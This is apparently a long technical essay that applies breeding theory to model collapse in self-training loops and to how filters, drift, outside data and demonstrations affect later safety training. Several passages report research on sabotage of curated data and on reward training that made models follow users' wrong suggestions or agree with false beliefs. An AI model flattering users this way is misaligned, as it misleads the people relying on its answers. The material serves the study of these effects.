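The other two columns differ only in how the learner treats the upper tail. After the first cut, the kept outputs thin out above the bar only as quickly as the original curve, which had a standard deviation of 1. The refitted curve has a standard deviation of 0.47, so very high values, which the next round needs, are much rarer under it than among the kept outputs. A learner can therefore stop the loop even if it reproduces the average and spread of its training data almost perfectly.

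The refitted loop also narrows much further than a herd under the same selection, because refitting a bell curve adds no variance. In the Bulmer recursion, reproduction adds variance in every generation, and selecting the parents doesn't reduce the amount added.

### Fresh noise keeps the trait moving

*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses breeding theory to analyze diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It treats a measurable feature of the images as a trait that follows a bell curve, and uses truncation to represent the settings that favor some images over others. The calculation is similar to the one for the refitted bell curve, except that every round adds fresh noise with variance *E*.

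Let *c* be the fraction of the variance that remains after truncation. The total variance then follows

next variance = *c* × current variance + *E*.

The variance settles at *E*/(1 − *c*), whatever its starting value. If the filter keeps the top 20%, *c* is 0.22 and the variance settles at 1.28*E*. The theorem also gives the change in the average per round, which settles at *i c* / √(1 − *c*) times the noise's standard deviation, where *i* is the selection intensity. For the top 20%, the average keeps rising indefinitely by 0.35 noise standard deviations per round. If *E* is zero, the formulas reduce to those for the refitted loop, where the average stalls at 2.63.

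Two of the theorem's assumptions do not fit well together. The next model inherits all the variance of the kept images, including the variance from the last round's noise, but only part of the increase in their average, as if that noise were not passed on. A model that fully copied the kept images would inherit the full increase too, and its average would rise by about 1.58 noise standard deviations per round instead of 0.35. The variance would still settle at the same level, so the qualitative conclusion would not change.

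Yoon's result differs from Ferbach's, in which variance vanishes and progress stops, because their models differ in two ways. In Ferbach's curation-only loop, rewards have a maximum that the average can't pass, and nothing adds variation between rounds, so the variance doesn't recover once only the best outputs remain. Yoon's trait has no maximum, and the noise keeps producing images more extreme than the ones the previous round kept.

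Changing one assumption at a time gives intermediate results. If rewards have a maximum but noise keeps scattering outputs below it, the average stops rising but some variance remains. The loops with reference data behave this way because the reference data restores poorer outputs in every round. If the trait has no maximum and nothing adds variation, the outcome depends on the filter and the learner, as in the bell-curve table.

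Ordinary sampling adds no new variation for a perfect learner, because its randomness is already part of the distribution the learner copies. Yoon's noise would have to come from something that spreads the outputs more widely than the kept ones, such as a higher temperature or imperfect copying. The noise must also affect the trait in question, so random changes in wording would not restore warnings about a dangerous crossing.

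### Curators who disagree

Zhao and colleagues find that differences in people's tastes do not keep outputs varied in their mathematical model. They add a random personal taste to the reward of each output on display. With very large *K*, the loop behaves as if a single curator gave each output its average weight over all tastes. Without reference data, it still collapses to the outputs with the highest average weight.

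Suppose half the curators give answer X a weight of 9 and the other half give it 1, while everyone gives answer Y a weight of 4. X averages 5 and Y averages 4, so repeated filtering eventually leaves only X, even though half the curators prefer Y.

This result depends on how the tastes enter. Zhao and colleagues draw them independently for each output on display, as if a different person had rated each one. If one person instead compares all the outputs, the large-*K* rule becomes

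next *p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × average over curators of [curator's weight for *x* / that curator's average weight].

Under this rule, X settles at 27% and Y at 73%. Each curator makes one pick, so a strong preference counts no more than a weak one. When either answer becomes rare, the curators who prefer it still choose it whenever it appears, and its share recovers. Disagreement can therefore preserve variation, but only if developers keep each person's picks separate instead of averaging everyone's scores first.

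Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, use the same kind of mixture to study sabotage. They imagine a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. If a fraction φ of the picks follow the saboteurs' weights *v* and the rest follow the true weights *w*, the large-*K* rule gives

gain in average *w* = (1 − φ) × variance of *w* / average *w* + φ × covariance of *w* and *v* / average *v*.

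If the saboteurs tend to favor outputs that real users also like, the covariance is positive, the average still rises every round, and the loop converges as it would without them. If the covariance is negative, Wei and Zhang cannot guarantee convergence, and the average may oscillate or stay below its maximum.

Sabotage can fail even when the covariance is negative. Suppose a good answer has a true weight of 3 and a saboteurs' weight of 1, and a bad answer has the reverse. The covariance is negative as long as both answers remain, but the good answer still takes over completely if saboteurs make less than 25% of the picks. If they make 30%, the good answer settles at a 90% share, and if they make 40%, it settles at 70%.

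Wei and Zhang also conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defense. Their evidence is a lower bound that falls below the average for real data when the covariance is negative. This does not by itself prove that the model gets worse, but the two-answer example shows that it can. If the real data contain each answer half the time and saboteurs make 60% of the picks, the good answer falls to 30% without real data and to 46% with an equal mix of real and curated data, still below its 50% share in the real data.

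### Filters that echo the corpus

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) studies whether a loop loses complex patterns as well as rare answers. It uses n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it. A trigram model, for example, uses only the previous two tokens. Many such models learn from a shared body of text and publish new text into it. Before choosing a token, they also check how the text could continue over the next few steps.

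Riis compares two ways of deciding what enters the shared text. Descriptive publication adds whatever the models generate. At any stable point, the text contains only patterns that the short-window models can produce, and looking ahead no longer helps. Normative publication favors text that meets an outside standard, such as correctness. If the standard requires patterns that no short-window model can produce, those patterns persist in the text.

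For example, suppose that in every group of four tokens the last repeats the first. A trigram model predicts each token from only the previous two, so it breaks this pattern when it generates new text. If all of that text is published, the pattern disappears. A filter that favors groups with the repeat preserves the pattern by restoring it every round. Even a fixed filter therefore keeps changing the data indefinitely, because the model never fully learns the pattern.

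Riis proves the normative result only for soft rules, which favor some texts by degree, and not for all hard cutoffs. Modern language models also use far more than a few tokens of context, so any patterns they lost this way would be subtler. A filter can also preserve structure while reducing variety. When Riis ran a trigram model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, a look-ahead filter let the model continue longer without falling back on shorter contexts, but the text became more repetitive.

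A filter that rewards agreement narrows the model further than publishing everything. If an answer's weight is proportional to its current probability, the large-*K* rule squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. An answer that starts at 60% against a single alternative then rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct. Loops that keep the majority answer tend to have a similar effect, because the model's own answers determine the reward.

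### Repeated self-distillation without a filter

A model can also narrow with unlimited data and no filter if its training favors simple solutions. Suppose a model learns to predict a number from some inputs, and its training penalizes complicated functions. A second model then learns from the first one's predictions, a third from the second's, and so on. Chance plays no part because each model passes on exact predictions instead of random samples.

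In kernel ridge regression, a standard version of this problem, the training data break down into separate patterns. Each round multiplies the strength of a pattern by *d*/(*d* + *c*), where *d* measures how easily the model can represent the pattern and *c* is the size of the penalty. After *t* rounds, a pattern keeps (*d*/(*d* + *c*))ᵗ of its strength. If one round keeps 90% of an easy pattern, 50% of a moderate one and 10% of a hard one, five rounds keep 59%, 3% and 0.001%. Later models rely on fewer and fewer patterns, although their design still allows every pattern.

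Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett proved a more general version in 2020, in which a fixed tolerance for error determines the penalty in each round. The first few rounds can improve predictions by removing random errors in the original data, which often resemble hard patterns. Further rounds remove useful patterns too, and eventually predictions shrink toward zero. The theory covers models that predict numbers under an explicit penalty, so it does not show how quickly a language model trained on its own sampled text would lose its harder patterns.

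## Chance losses from finite samples, and what replaces them

A real loop samples a limited number of outputs, so it can lose rare ones by chance even if the learner is perfect. Geneticists call this drift, and since about 1930 they have described it with the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation is drawn at random, with replacement, from the previous one.

### Retraining as resampling

Suppose developers draw *n* outputs from a model, and the next model reproduces each answer's frequency in that sample. An answer with probability *p* has an expected new frequency of *p*, but chance variation in the sample gives that frequency a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. An answer missing from the sample disappears, and later models that copy in the same way can't bring it back.

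These random changes reduce diversity on average. Let *H* be the chance that two samples from the model differ. Two samples from the next model each copy one of the *n* training outputs. With probability 1/*n* they copy the same one and must match. Otherwise they copy two separate draws from the old model, which differ with probability *H*. Therefore

expected next *H* = (1 − 1/*n*) × *H*.

The variance of any trait score falls by the same factor, because variance is half the average squared difference between two samples. (Robertson's herds lose 1/(2*N*) per generation instead, because each animal carries two copies of every gene.)

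Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the same formula and call it a narrow result about resampling, not a general model of neural training. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, builds a larger framework on it, representing a model as a set of probabilities over separate items, such as facts, skills or modes of behavior. His simulations match the formula to within 0.5%. The paper is a single-author preprint, and he reports that AI models wrote the code and the first draft. Readers can check the formulas by hand, but other researchers would need to repeat the network experiments to confirm them.

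The loss also occurs when behavior varies continuously instead of falling into separate items. If a learner fits a bell curve to *n* samples by maximum likelihood, the expected variance of the fitted curve is 1 − 1/*n* times that of the original distribution. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes a more general result by Xu and colleagues, in which a fixed sample size makes a model's continuous parameters drift ever further from their true values and its diversity vanish with high probability.

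Riis proved a version of the drift result in which some text survives from one round to the next. In each round, a share α of a body of *M* words is replaced by words drawn at their current frequencies. If *k* of the *M* words belong to some minority, the expected number stays at *k*, but the actual number changes at random until the minority has either vanished or taken over the whole text. Because the expected number stays at *k*, the probability of takeover is *k*/*M* and the probability of extinction is 1 − *k*/*M*. The share α affects only the speed. Full replacement is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, and replacing a quarter of the text each round slows drift to 44% of its speed under full replacement.

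Riis also retrained trigram models on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. After 12 rounds of full replacement, 41% to 47% of the original vocabulary remained, but only 17% to 21% of the distinct three-word sequences did. A sequence is easier to lose than a word because all three of its words must reappear in the same order.

Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, estimate how long a rare answer lasts. If an answer has *k* expected copies in the first sample, its chance of surviving *t* rounds is about

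1 − e^(−2*k*/*t*).

An answer with one expected copy has about a 10% chance of surviving 20 rounds, and one with ten expected copies has about a 63% chance. The approximation is rough for the first few rounds.

### How a filter speeds up drift

In these formulas, *n* is the number of outputs the next model learns from. A filter that discards most outputs therefore speeds up drift, even in traits it does not score. The table assumes 1,000 samples per round and a behavior that starts in 2% of outputs.

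| Share kept | *n* | Diversity left after 20 rounds | Diversity left after 100 rounds | Chance that the behavior survives 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| 50% | 500 | 96% | 82% | 63% |
| 5% | 50 | 67% | 13% | 10% |

Developers can avoid the extra drift by sampling more. If they draw 20,000 outputs and keep 1,000, they filter as strictly as if they kept 50 of 1,000, but drift is no faster than with 1,000 unfiltered samples. Training several times on the same 50 outputs would not help, because it adds no new samples.

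*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) tests this point. Le retrained a trigram model for 12 rounds on 30,000 tokens of its own text, starting from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Without a filter, the training text kept 20% of its rare words. Discarding half the samples at random did not change that figure when he kept the training text at 30,000 tokens.

The table's figures also depend on the trait being independent of the score. It was not independent in the museum example, where the clarity filter removed every answer with the warning, while a random choice of 300 answers would have included about 30 of them. Le found a similar effect with filters that favor likely text. In OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, keeping the half of the samples to which the model assigned the highest probability left 5% of the rare words after ten rounds, compared with 57% for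 a random half. The table's figure of 67% is therefore too optimistic for any trait that tends to accompany low scores.

The right value of *n* for a language model is also unclear. If each prompt were a separate population, a loop that kept one answer per prompt would have an *n* of 1 and would lose all variation on every prompt in one round. If all prompts formed a single population, *n* could be in the thousands. Training on one prompt changes the answers to others, so the value for a general trait such as tone is probably somewhere in between. Breeders face a similar problem and estimate the effective population size from the variation a herd loses. Developers could do the same with an unfiltered loop if they first rule out other causes of narrowing, such as truncated sampling.

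### Networks that smooth and networks that sharpen

Some networks behave almost exactly like the ideal copier. Benati and colleagues trained a small network to predict sequences with 30 possible states, then retrained it on its own predictions, using 100,000 samples per round, until one state disappeared. Over 100 runs, this took 311 rounds on average, and the spread of times closely matched their formula, which uses only the sample size and the starting frequencies.

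Gilestro's networks departed from the ideal in opposite directions. Both of his sequence models, one recurrent and one feed-forward, smoothed the distribution by giving some probability to items missing from their training data, so they lost variation more slowly than drift predicts. But much of the variation they kept was spurious, so counting surviving items overstated how well they preserved the true distribution. For these models he instead measured KL divergence from the true distribution, which also penalizes wrong proportions.

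His image model was a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and can then generate new ones. It made common outputs more common. He trained it on handwritten digits, which he sorted by digit and by three stroke thicknesses into 30 kinds. In each round, he trained a new copy only on images generated by the previous copy. Within 15 rounds, only one kind remained. When real digits made up about 10% of the training data, all 30 survived.

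Gilestro could reproduce both departures by adding one setting to the copying step, a mutation rate for smoothing or a temperature for sharpening. Developers could in principle measure this setting for their own model and use it to correct the drift formula. Whether the model smooths or sharpens matters most, because a sharpening model loses rare behaviors faster than the table above indicates.

Le's pretrained language model, OPT-125m, departed from the ideal for another reason. Drift predicted the rare-word losses of his trigram models to within 0.03 in every round, but OPT-125m kept 59% of its rare words after ten unfiltered rounds, compared with the 33% that drift predicted. Le restarted each round from the original pretrained weights, which could supply words missing from the training text.

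To test this explanation, Le compared restarting with continuing from the previous round's weights. The models learned from abstracts of computing papers written after OPT's pretraining, and 30% of the text in each round was fresh. In late rounds, the restarted models' prediction error on rare words was 0.48 nats higher than that of models trained only on fresh text. The continued models' error was 0.83 nats higher, and the gap was still growing.

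Continuing worked better than restarting when the knowledge was new. Le invented 2,000 people, each with a home city, so that pretraining could not have covered them. With 30% fresh text, the continued models named the right city for 65% of the people, compared with 19% for the restarted models. Restarting seems to protect what the original model knew, but it discards what later rounds added.

### How many outside samples a loop needs

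Now suppose that each round adds *m* samples from a fixed outside source, like the reference data in Ferbach's loops. Gilestro calls this grounding and compares it to immigration. When outside samples are a small minority, diversity settles at about

2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of the source's diversity.

This result follows from tracing two outputs back through earlier rounds. In each round, both copy the same output with probability about 1/*n*, and one of them came from outside with probability about 2*m*/*n*. If they reach a shared output first, they match. If one reaches the outside source first, they are as likely to differ as two samples from that source. Reaching the outside source is 2*m* times as likely in each round as reaching a shared output, so it happens first with probability 2*m*/(2*m* + 1).

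The size of the inherited sample cancels out. One outside sample per round preserves two thirds of the source's diversity and ten preserve 95%, whether the loop inherits 200 outputs or two million. The exact formula, which also covers larger outside shares, is

*H* = (source's *H*) × *m*(2*n* + *m* − 1) / (*n* + 2*nm* + *m*²).

Gilestro checked it with 1,000 items, 200 inherited samples per round and 100 simulated lineages. Conservation biologists use a similar rule of thumb, one migrant per generation, to keep small populations from losing diversity.

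The outside *share* determines how quickly a narrowed model reaches the eventual level given by the formula. In Gilestro's model, the expected fraction of the output distribution that traces back to the outside source after *t* rounds is 1 − (1 − share)^*t*. This fraction reaches one half in about seven rounds if ten of every 100 training samples come from outside, but takes about 690 rounds if ten of every 10,000 do. Developers who want to repair a narrowed model within a few rounds therefore need a substantial share of outside samples as well as a sufficient number of them.

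Overall diversity can also stay high while rare behaviors disappear. A behavior with frequency *p* appears at least once among *m* outside samples with probability of about 1 − e^(−*mp*). If a behavior occurs once in 10,000 outputs, ten samples per round include it only 0.1% of the time, and 10,000 include it 63% of the time. Preserving a behavior therefore takes on the order of 1/*p* outside samples per round. Gilestro treats this as a minimum, because the next round of sampling can lose a behavior that appears only once.

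In Le's experiments, a trigram model whose training text was 10% fresh received 3,000 new tokens per round. The formula predicts that this would preserve over 99.9% of word diversity, but only 49% of the rare words from Darwin's book survived. Outside samples are more effective when they are targeted. In Gilestro's simulation with ten topics, using all the outside samples on one topic preserved about half of its rare items, while spreading the same number evenly preserved 7% of rare items.

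Whether the count or the share matters also depends on the goal. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that models stay within a stable region when the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that developers must use far less synthetic than real data to keep the whole distribution close to the original, which is a stricter goal than preserving most of the diversity. *Position* (2025) notes that a minimum share of real data can be enough to prevent collapse without being necessary. For example, if developers keep all past data as they add synthetic data, the share of real data falls toward zero, but the model need not collapse.

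Zenil and colleagues prove that a model can converge to the outside source even if the outside share shrinks to zero, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds is infinite and the number of outside samples per round keeps growing. This result fits both views, and it agrees with Gilestro's formula, in which the shortfall of 1/(2*m* + 1) disappears only as *m* grows.

The evidence from trained networks is more limited. Gilestro cites an experiment by Kazdan and colleagues in which the number of real samples predicted collapse better than their proportion did. He also reports that his image model needed 10% real digits to keep every kind of digit, while 5% real data preserved 95% of overall diversity in his simulation, and he attributes the difference to sharpening. But by his own rule, percentages from training sets of different sizes are not comparable, and the two figures also measure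 different things.

### Stored ancestors and permanent losses

An older copy of the model can act as the outside source. Developers can sample from it in every round, and the formulas above then apply with the older copy's diversity in place of the source's. They can also average its weights with the current model's, which is one form of model merging.

Gilestro tested weight averaging on three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Over six rounds, each lineage learned six skills from public datasets, one per round, while continuing to train on the old ones. Merging lowered the final average accuracy. Lineages that never merged reached 0.80, those that merged with their own ancestor from three rounds earlier reached 0.66, and those that merged in every round with a current model from another lineage reached 0.27. The experiment did not test whether merging with an ancestor can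 restore lost variation, because the models learned from real data and the unmerged ones had kept their old skills.

Another of his experiments comes closer to such a test. He trained pairs of small image classifiers until each had forgotten the classes that only the other had learned. Each scored about 0.50 alone, but a network with the average of their weights scored 0.955. Merging failed when the two networks had learned conflicting labels for the same images. Merging with an ancestor might fail for the same reason if later rounds have deliberately changed a behavior that the ancestor still has.

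When models have lost different answers, combining them can recover the losses, as crossing lines does in breeding, but the result depends on how they are combined. If only one of four models still produces a rare answer, averaging the four output distributions cuts the answer's frequency to a quarter of its frequency in that model. Gilestro proves that for very rare answers, a model trained on samples from this average is no more likely to retain the answer than a model trained on samples from one of the four chosen at random. He suggests keeping the models separate and sending each question to the one that handles it best. On hard tasks with a seven-billion-parameter model, this approach scored 0.50, while averaging the models' weights scored 0.41.

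All these methods need a source that still contains the lost behavior. In Gilestro's simulations, once a lineage's own collapsed output becomes its new reference, the lineage never regains the lost items, however much data is added, because the simulation draws that data from the new reference, which no longer contains them. Developers could face the same problem if they deleted the original model and data and treated current outputs as the standard.

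In Gilestro's model, diversity settles at the same level wherever it starts. Even a fully collapsed lineage would therefore return to that level if it received samples from the original source, although this could take hundreds of rounds if their share were small. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls recovery after collapse "nearly impossible," which is too pessimistic for a loop whose developers have kept that source.

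## What theory predicts for a later safety filter

The arguments for weak and for strong correction both start from an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models. Let *w* be the factor by which a training step multiplies an output's probability, and let *s* be the output's score on the trait. Then

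change in the average of *s* = covariance of *w* and *s*.

The full equation has a second term for traits whose score can change while the output stays the same, such as a pattern in the model's internal activations. This term is zero for traits that can be scored from the text alone, such as whether an answer contains a warning, because the score doesn't depend on which model wrote the text.

If outputs do not differ in *s*, the covariance is zero and no filter can change the average of *s*. Soubki and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They rewarded quality and tracked a trait they did not reward. The trait increased when better answers tended to have it and decreased when worse answers did. It could not change if no answer had it.

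Many safety behaviors are either present or absent. For a behavior with probability *p*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the equation becomes

change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (average weight with the behavior − average weight without it) / average weight of all outputs,

where an output's weight measures how strongly training favors it. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the behavior's variance. It is 0.16 when the behavior occurs in 20% of outputs and only 0.0001 when it occurs in one of 10,000.

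### Why a narrowed model may be harder to correct

Suppose the museum's developers use a soft filter that keeps answers with a warning ten times as often as answers without one. If the next model copies the kept answers exactly, each round multiplies the odds of a warning, *p*/(1 − *p*), by ten. The table shows this for three starting points, assuming unlimited samples.

| Rounds of correction | Broad model | Narrower model | Very narrow model |
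|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 71% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 96% | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 91% | 9% |
| 4 | 99.96% | 99% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.996% | 99.9% | 91% |

The broad model passes 90% in two rounds and the very narrow one in five, so making the behavior 2,000 times rarer adds only three rounds. But a developer who stopped after one round would see the broad model gain 51 percentage points and the very narrow one gain only 0.09. The very narrow model's gains then grow because the filter makes the behavior more common, which increases its variance. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a filter that multiplies the odds by nine raises a behavior from 10% to 50% and doubles the entropy of the outputs. Early corrective rounds can therefore make a narrowed model's behavior more varied.

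With limited samples, correction may not start. If the behavior occurs once in 10,000 outputs and the developers draw 1,000, there is a 90% chance that no output has it, so the filter has nothing to favor. If that rate held in later rounds, the developers would wait about ten rounds on average for the first example.

They could also draw more samples, but they would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, compared with 14 for a behavior that occurs 20% of the time. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that longer training on the same outputs cannot compensate for missing ones in reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards and a penalty β for moving away from the starting model. If the stored samples miss outputs that would account for a share *m* of the ideal model's answers, even a perfect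 optimizer falls short of the best result by β log(1/(1 − *m*)), which is 2.3β for *m* = 0.9.

Correction is even slower if the developers keep the old filter running. Suppose the clarity filter favors answers without a warning by a factor of four. When both filters apply to every output, the odds of a warning rise by a factor of only 2.5 per round. The broad model then needs four rounds to pass 90%, and the very narrow one needs 13.

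These calculations assume that developers filter outputs and then train the model until it copies what they kept. Reinforcement learning often follows the gradient of the expected reward instead, and low variation slows it much more. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation to the power 2/3, so it can be tiny even when the model's answers are far from the best available. They give reversing an existing behavior as a typical case, since nearly all the model's likely answers may then be about equally bad.

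A model with one adjustable number, the log-odds of giving a warning, shows how large the difference can be. If warnings earn a reward of 1 and other answers earn 0, the gradient is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a warning. With a constant step size, raising *p* from 0.01% to 90% takes about 500 times as long as raising it from 20% to 90%. Under exact copying, starting from 0.01% takes two and a half times as many rounds as starting from 20%. Many optimizers rescale their steps, which could shorten the delay if every prompt had a weak gradient. But Razin and colleagues point out that the rescaling applies to a whole batch, so prompts with little variation in reward still contribute very little compared with the others.

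Training speed also depends on the scorer. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model very slowly if it gives that model's probable outputs nearly the same score. Their lower limit on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the limit tenfold. They also show that the same reward model can give varied scores to one language model's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's. A scorer that worked before narrowing may therefore need replacing. If no answer names the dangerous crossing, for example, a scorer that gives partial credit for general advice about traffic might still produce different scores for the filter to select on.

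### Why a narrowed model may be easier to correct

Few safety scorers measure safety alone. A scorer for warnings might also give higher marks to clear answers, so some answers would pass the filter because they were clear. If safety and clarity vary independently and the next model copies the kept answers, the breeder's equation gives

response in safety = selection intensity × variance from safety / standard deviation of the whole score.

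Suppose safety contributes a variance of 1 to the score and clarity contributes 3. The score's standard deviation is 2, so safety rises by 0.5 per unit of selection intensity. If earlier rounds have reduced the clarity variance to 0.5 and left the safety variance unchanged, safety rises by 1/√1.5, or about 0.82. This gain is 63% larger because clarity has less influence on which outputs the filter selects.

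This advantage can persist despite some loss of safety variation. With the clarity part at 0.5, the variance from safety could fall by half before the response dropped back to 0.5. But if the earlier rounds reduced both the safety and clarity parts to a sixth of their former size, the response would be only 0.20. Some irrelevant variation also comes from outside the model, such as disagreement among human raters. That disagreement may be as large as before, and it limits the response no matter how uniform the outputs are.

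Safety may also vary more than the old score suggests. Suppose an earlier filter kept the 20% of outputs with the highest sum of clarity and safety, which started out independent and equally variable. By Dekkers's formula for how selection on one trait changes the covariance of two others, the variance of the sum falls to 22% of its original value, but the variance of safety falls only to 61%. The two qualities offset each other in the total, as in the earlier example of clarity and friendliness. A new filter for safety alone could use this remaining variation, but each point of safety gained would lower clarity by about 0.64 points.

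A model whose answers vary less is also easier to test. If the standard deviation of a score halves, a quarter as many samples give an equally precise estimate of its average. A fault in the model's dominant answer appears in almost every sample, whereas developers need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 5% of answers. Knowing what is wrong helps them target the filter.

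A small test, however, can easily miss rare harm. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 outputs, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 samples will contain none. According to a formula that Wu and colleagues use, 1,000 clean samples show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 harmful answers in a million. A model that answers the tested prompts uniformly may also behave differently on other prompts.

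### When earlier filtering reaches safety behavior

An earlier filter for clarity reduces the variation in safety only to the extent that clarity and safety are correlated. If *r* is the correlation between a trait and the filter's score, one round of truncation selection leaves a fraction 1 − *kr*² of the trait's variance, where *k* depends on the share of samples kept. Keeping the top 20% gives *k* = 0.78, so the trait loses about 7% of its variance when *r* is 0.3 and 50% when *r* is 0.8.

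Repeating the same filter can narrow the safety trait only up to a limit. If the traits follow a joint normal distribution and the learner refits that distribution each round, the filter can eventually remove all variation in its own score. But it doesn't reduce the variation in the safety trait that is unrelated to that score, so at least 1 − *r*² of the trait's original variance remains, where *r* is the original correlation between the trait and the score.

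| Correlation with the old score | Safety variance left after one round | Left when the old score no longer varies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 93% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 36% |
| 1 | 22% | 0% |

The table leaves out chance losses, which affect traits whether or not they correlate with the score. It also assumes a straight-line relationship between each trait and the score. If the relationship has another shape, a filter can remove a behavior completely, as the clarity filter removed the warning in the museum example.

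The loss of variance depends on the square of *r*, so negative and positive correlations of the same size remove equal amounts. A negative correlation also lowers average safety, which can matter more. In the refitted loop from the mathematics of repeated filtering, the old score rises by 2.63 standard deviations before it stalls. With *r* = −0.3, average safety falls by 0.79 of its original standard deviations, and about 20% of outputs still reach the original average. With *r* = −0.8, it falls by 2.10, and only about one output in 4,400 reaches that average. A moderate difference in correlation can therefore leave a later filter with many good examples to select from or almost none.

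Soubki and colleagues produced a drop of this kind by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, agreeing with them tended to earn a reward. After 100 updates, models trained this way followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test, so a later filter for independent answers would have had few to keep. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change.

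Shapira and colleagues report that rewards learned from human preferences often favor agreeing with users' false beliefs. Correlations between ordinary rewards and safety behavior are therefore a practical concern, though their size will vary with the reward and the behavior.

A model's answers can also vary in each of two qualities and still lack the combination that developers want. Breeders handle this case with the *G* matrix, a table of the traits' variances and covariances. *Method of Moments Estimation of High-Dimensional Covariance Using a Parametric Model* (Johnstone, Wu and Xie, 2026) describes this matrix as setting the rate and direction of evolution. Multiplying *G* by the strength of selection on each trait gives the response of all the traits together. Suppose every answer with a warning is long and every answer without one is short. Selecting for warnings alone works but also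 lengthens the answers. Selecting for warnings and brevity with equal force changes neither trait, because the two responses cancel. Measures of overall diversity, or of each trait on its own, would not reveal this problem.

The next table illustrates how these effects combine. The safety of a broad model's outputs has a variance of 1, and the safety scorer adds a clarity component with a variance of 3. One earlier round of filtering keeps the top 20% of outputs by clarity. The last two columns give the approximate response in safety per unit of selection intensity. All figures are in standard deviations of the original safety trait.

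| Correlation of safety and clarity | Change in average safety from the clarity round | Response without the clarity round | Response after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −1.12 | −0.35 | 0.26 |
| −0.3 | −0.42 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | +0.42 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | +1.12 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The clarity round strengthens the response to the later safety round in every row except the last, where it has already raised safety. In the first row, the scorer weights clarity so heavily that filtering with it would have made the broad model less safe. The same filtering makes the narrowed model safer, but that model starts 1.12 standard deviations lower in safety than the broad model, and a safety round that keeps the top 20% recovers only about a third of that gap.

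The benefit of narrowing depends on the flaw in the scorer. If the scorer measured only safety, the broad model's response would be 1.00 in every row. The clarity round would lower it to 0.96 for correlations of ±0.3 and to 0.71 for ±0.8, and would never raise it. Narrowing is therefore most likely to help when something other than safety strongly affects the safety score, the earlier filter removed that influence, and safety was only weakly correlated with the earlier score.

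### Selection and instruction

All of these limits apply to filters, which choose among answers the model already gives. Developers can also train the model on demonstrations written by people or by another model. These work like the outside samples that replace variation lost by chance, and they can teach a behavior even if the model has not produced it recently or at all.

In the one-number model, a demonstration of a warning gives a gradient of 1 − *p*, while the reward gives *p*(1 − *p*). For a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, the demonstration's gradient is 10,000 times larger. A modest number of demonstrations can therefore start a correction that filtering completes. If demonstrations make up 10% of one round's training data and the model copies the data exactly, warnings rise to about 10%. Two rounds with the tenfold filter then raise the rate to 92%, without the risk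 that the first sample contains no warnings.

The 2023 experiments by Razin and colleagues support this order of steps. They used two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards that hardly varied between answers, and reinforcement learning barely raised those rewards. Higher learning rates, a different temperature and an entropy bonus did not solve the problem. A short phase of training on demonstrations worked much better. On some datasets, demonstrations for 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached with demonstrations for all of them. The low variation came from a mismatch between the models and the tasks, so the experiments do not show how a model narrowed by its own outputs would respond.

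Wu and colleagues found a related contrast in mathematics when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning and by a reinforcement learning method called DAPO. They counted the problems each model solved at least once in 256 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or raised that number on all six test sets, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, the original model solved 63% of the problems, the supervised model 67% and the DAPO model 55%, although the DAPO model did better when each model had only one attempt.

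Instruction also has drawbacks. Razin and colleagues note that good demonstrations are expensive and that some goals, such as less toxic or less biased answers, are hard to convey through example answers. Developers often choose filters for those goals because judging an answer is easier than writing one. A model may also learn the demonstrated behavior only for prompts that resemble the examples.

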